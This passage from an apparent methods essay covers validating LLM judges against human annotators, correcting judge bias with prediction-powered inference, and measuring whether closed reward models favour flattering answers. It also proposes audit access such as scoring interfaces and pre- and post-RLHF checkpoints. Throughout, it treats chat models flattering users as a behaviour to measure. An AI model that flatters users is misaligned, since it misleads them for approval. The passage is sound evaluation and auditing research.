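The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

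The size of the allowance can decide the result. Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge does at least as well as a person on 80, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 85. The judge trails by 5 points, with a standard error of about 6 points. It clearly beats this person if the allowance is 20 points, but if the allowance is 10, the evidence is too weak, even though the gap is smaller than the allowance. Experts get the larger allowance because they cost more, so the same verdicts could justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker.

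Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on comparisons from MT-Bench, the source of the well-known 80% agreement figure, and none passed. Passing was hard because the data had only three annotators and 120 items, with about two labels per item. GPT-4o's failure is therefore weak evidence that it judges worse than a person, but it does show that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a pass.

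The original test needs the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement falls too far. By default, disagreement may grow by up to a tenth. If the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, their disagreement is 0.70, so adding the judge's labels may lower alpha by at most 0.07.

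Omar and colleagues found that 35% of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and 47% passed with each judge's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while the two GPT-5.6 models each passed on about half of theirs. On one dataset about persuasion, no judge passed with any prompt. A pass on one task therefore doesn't justify using the judge on another.

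A judge can also pass for the annotators as a group but fail for a subgroup. On a conversation-safety dataset, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge and the annotators share.

The test is least useful when people hardly agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once people's alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or recordings. It is probably also lower for Bharadwaj and colleagues' flattery pairs, because their voters agreed about as often as they would by chance. A pass on those pairs would mean very little. But people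 can disagree about individual pairs and still have a clear average preference, which a researcher can estimate from a modest number of human labels.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

A judge can supply thousands of verdicts, but their average may be biased. A small set of human labels avoids this bias but gives a noisy estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this trade-off and methods that combine the two sources. One such method, prediction-powered inference, makes no assumptions about how good the judge is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

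Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the judge picks the flattering answer in pair $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the same for people. With $N$ unlabelled pairs and $n$ labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i - f(x_i)\right).$$

The first term is the judge's skew on the unlabelled pairs. The second is the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled pairs, which corrects the judge's bias.

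Suppose the judge picks the flattering answer in 80% of 2,000 unlabelled pairs. On another 200 pairs, the researcher has both the judge's verdict and a human label:

| | People pick flattering | People pick plain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks flattering | 45% | 35% |
| Judge picks plain | 5% | 15% |

In the labelled pairs, the judge picks the flattering answer 80% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. The correction is therefore −30 percentage points, which lowers the judge's 80% to an estimate of 50% for people.

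Each term adds some uncertainty. The judge and people differ on 40% of the labelled pairs, and their average difference is −0.30, so the variance of that difference is $0.40 - 0.30^2 = 0.31$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000} + \frac{0.31}{200}} = \sqrt{0.00008 + 0.00155} \approx 4.0 \text{ points}.$$

The 200 human labels alone also give 50%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 3.5 points, so the researcher would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Almost all the uncertainty in the judge-based estimate comes from the correction, so even a million more verdicts from the judge would barely reduce it.

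*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's verdicts in both terms by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here the best weight is about 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 3.4 points. About 212 human labels alone would give the same precision, so the 2,000 extra verdicts help about as much as 12 more human labels.

A better judge would help much more. Suppose it matched people on 90% of pairs, its errors were split evenly between flattering and plain answers, and people still picked the flattering answer half the time. The standard error would then be 2.5 points even without the extra weighting, the same as with 400 human labels.

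The standard method also needs the labelled pairs to be a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes the researcher chooses items independently of the preferences already observed. A researcher who labels the most suspicious pairs first would need a newer version that allows for this.

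### Why this can't correct for a closed reward model

The corrected figure estimates the preferences of whoever supplied the labels, so with human labels it estimates how often people prefer flattery. Estimating how often OpenAI's reward model prefers it would require $h_i$ to be that model's choice on each labelled pair, which outsiders don't have.

Collecting more verdicts from the judge makes the first term more precise but leaves the correction unknown. Using more judges or a better prompt has the same problem, because the researcher cannot tell whether the new verdicts are closer to the reward model's.

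Human labels aren't a safe substitute, because reward models can differ from people. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' length pairs, for example, a researcher who corrected a judge with the human labels would have underestimated the open reward models' skew by 26 points.

A correction estimated from open reward models may not suit the closed one. Suppose the judge picks the flattering answer in 80% of pairs and five open reward models pick it in 35–65%. The correction could be anything from −45 to −15 points, and the right correction for the closed model might fall outside that range. The researcher would need to know how closely the closed model resembles the open ones, which is part of what the study was meant to find out.

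### Access that would settle the matter

Several limited forms of access would supply the missing labels.

Developers could help most by offering a scoring interface, where a researcher submits a prompt and an answer and receives a score. The researcher would then no longer need a stand-in. Testing 2,000 pairs would take 4,000 scores. A developer worried about the reward model being copied could return only which answer scored higher, which is enough to measure skew. The developer would also need to identify the reward model and the chat models it helped to train. If the reward came from a prompted judge, the interface should use the same model and rubric as training did.

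An auditor could estimate the reward model's skew on one feature from its scores for only 200 randomly chosen pairs, or 400 answers, with a standard error of at most about 3.5 points. If a prompted judge matched the reward model well on those pairs, its verdicts on other pairs could make the estimate more precise. The auditor should choose the pairs and keep them secret until the developer has committed to a version of the reward model for testing. The auditor could then publish the results without releasing individual scores.

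Publishing agreement figures would require giving outsiders the least access to the reward model. A developer could run its reward model and a public judge on the same public set of counterfactual pairs, then report how often both, only the judge, only the reward model, or neither picked the version with more of each feature. Outsiders could use these figures to correct the judge's results on similar pairs. But they would have to trust the developer's figures, and the correction could become outdated when the developer changed its reward model.

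An overall agreement rate is much less informative, even a direct one like the 76% that OpenAI's ARGO method achieved. Suppose a judge picks the flattering answer in 80% of pairs and agrees with the reward model on 76% of them. The reward model could then pick the flattering answer anywhere from 56% to 96% of the time. Even that range isn't guaranteed if the 76% is an average over ordinary comparisons, because agreement on these pairs could be lower.

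These forms of access would show what the reward model prefers, but not how training against it changes the chat model. For that, the developer could give an auditor the chat model's checkpoints from before and after RLHF, or publish how often each one flatters users on the same prompts. If flattery increased and the reward model favoured it, the reward model would be a plausible cause. To test this, the developer could repeat the training with a reward model corrected for flattery and see whether the increase disappeared.
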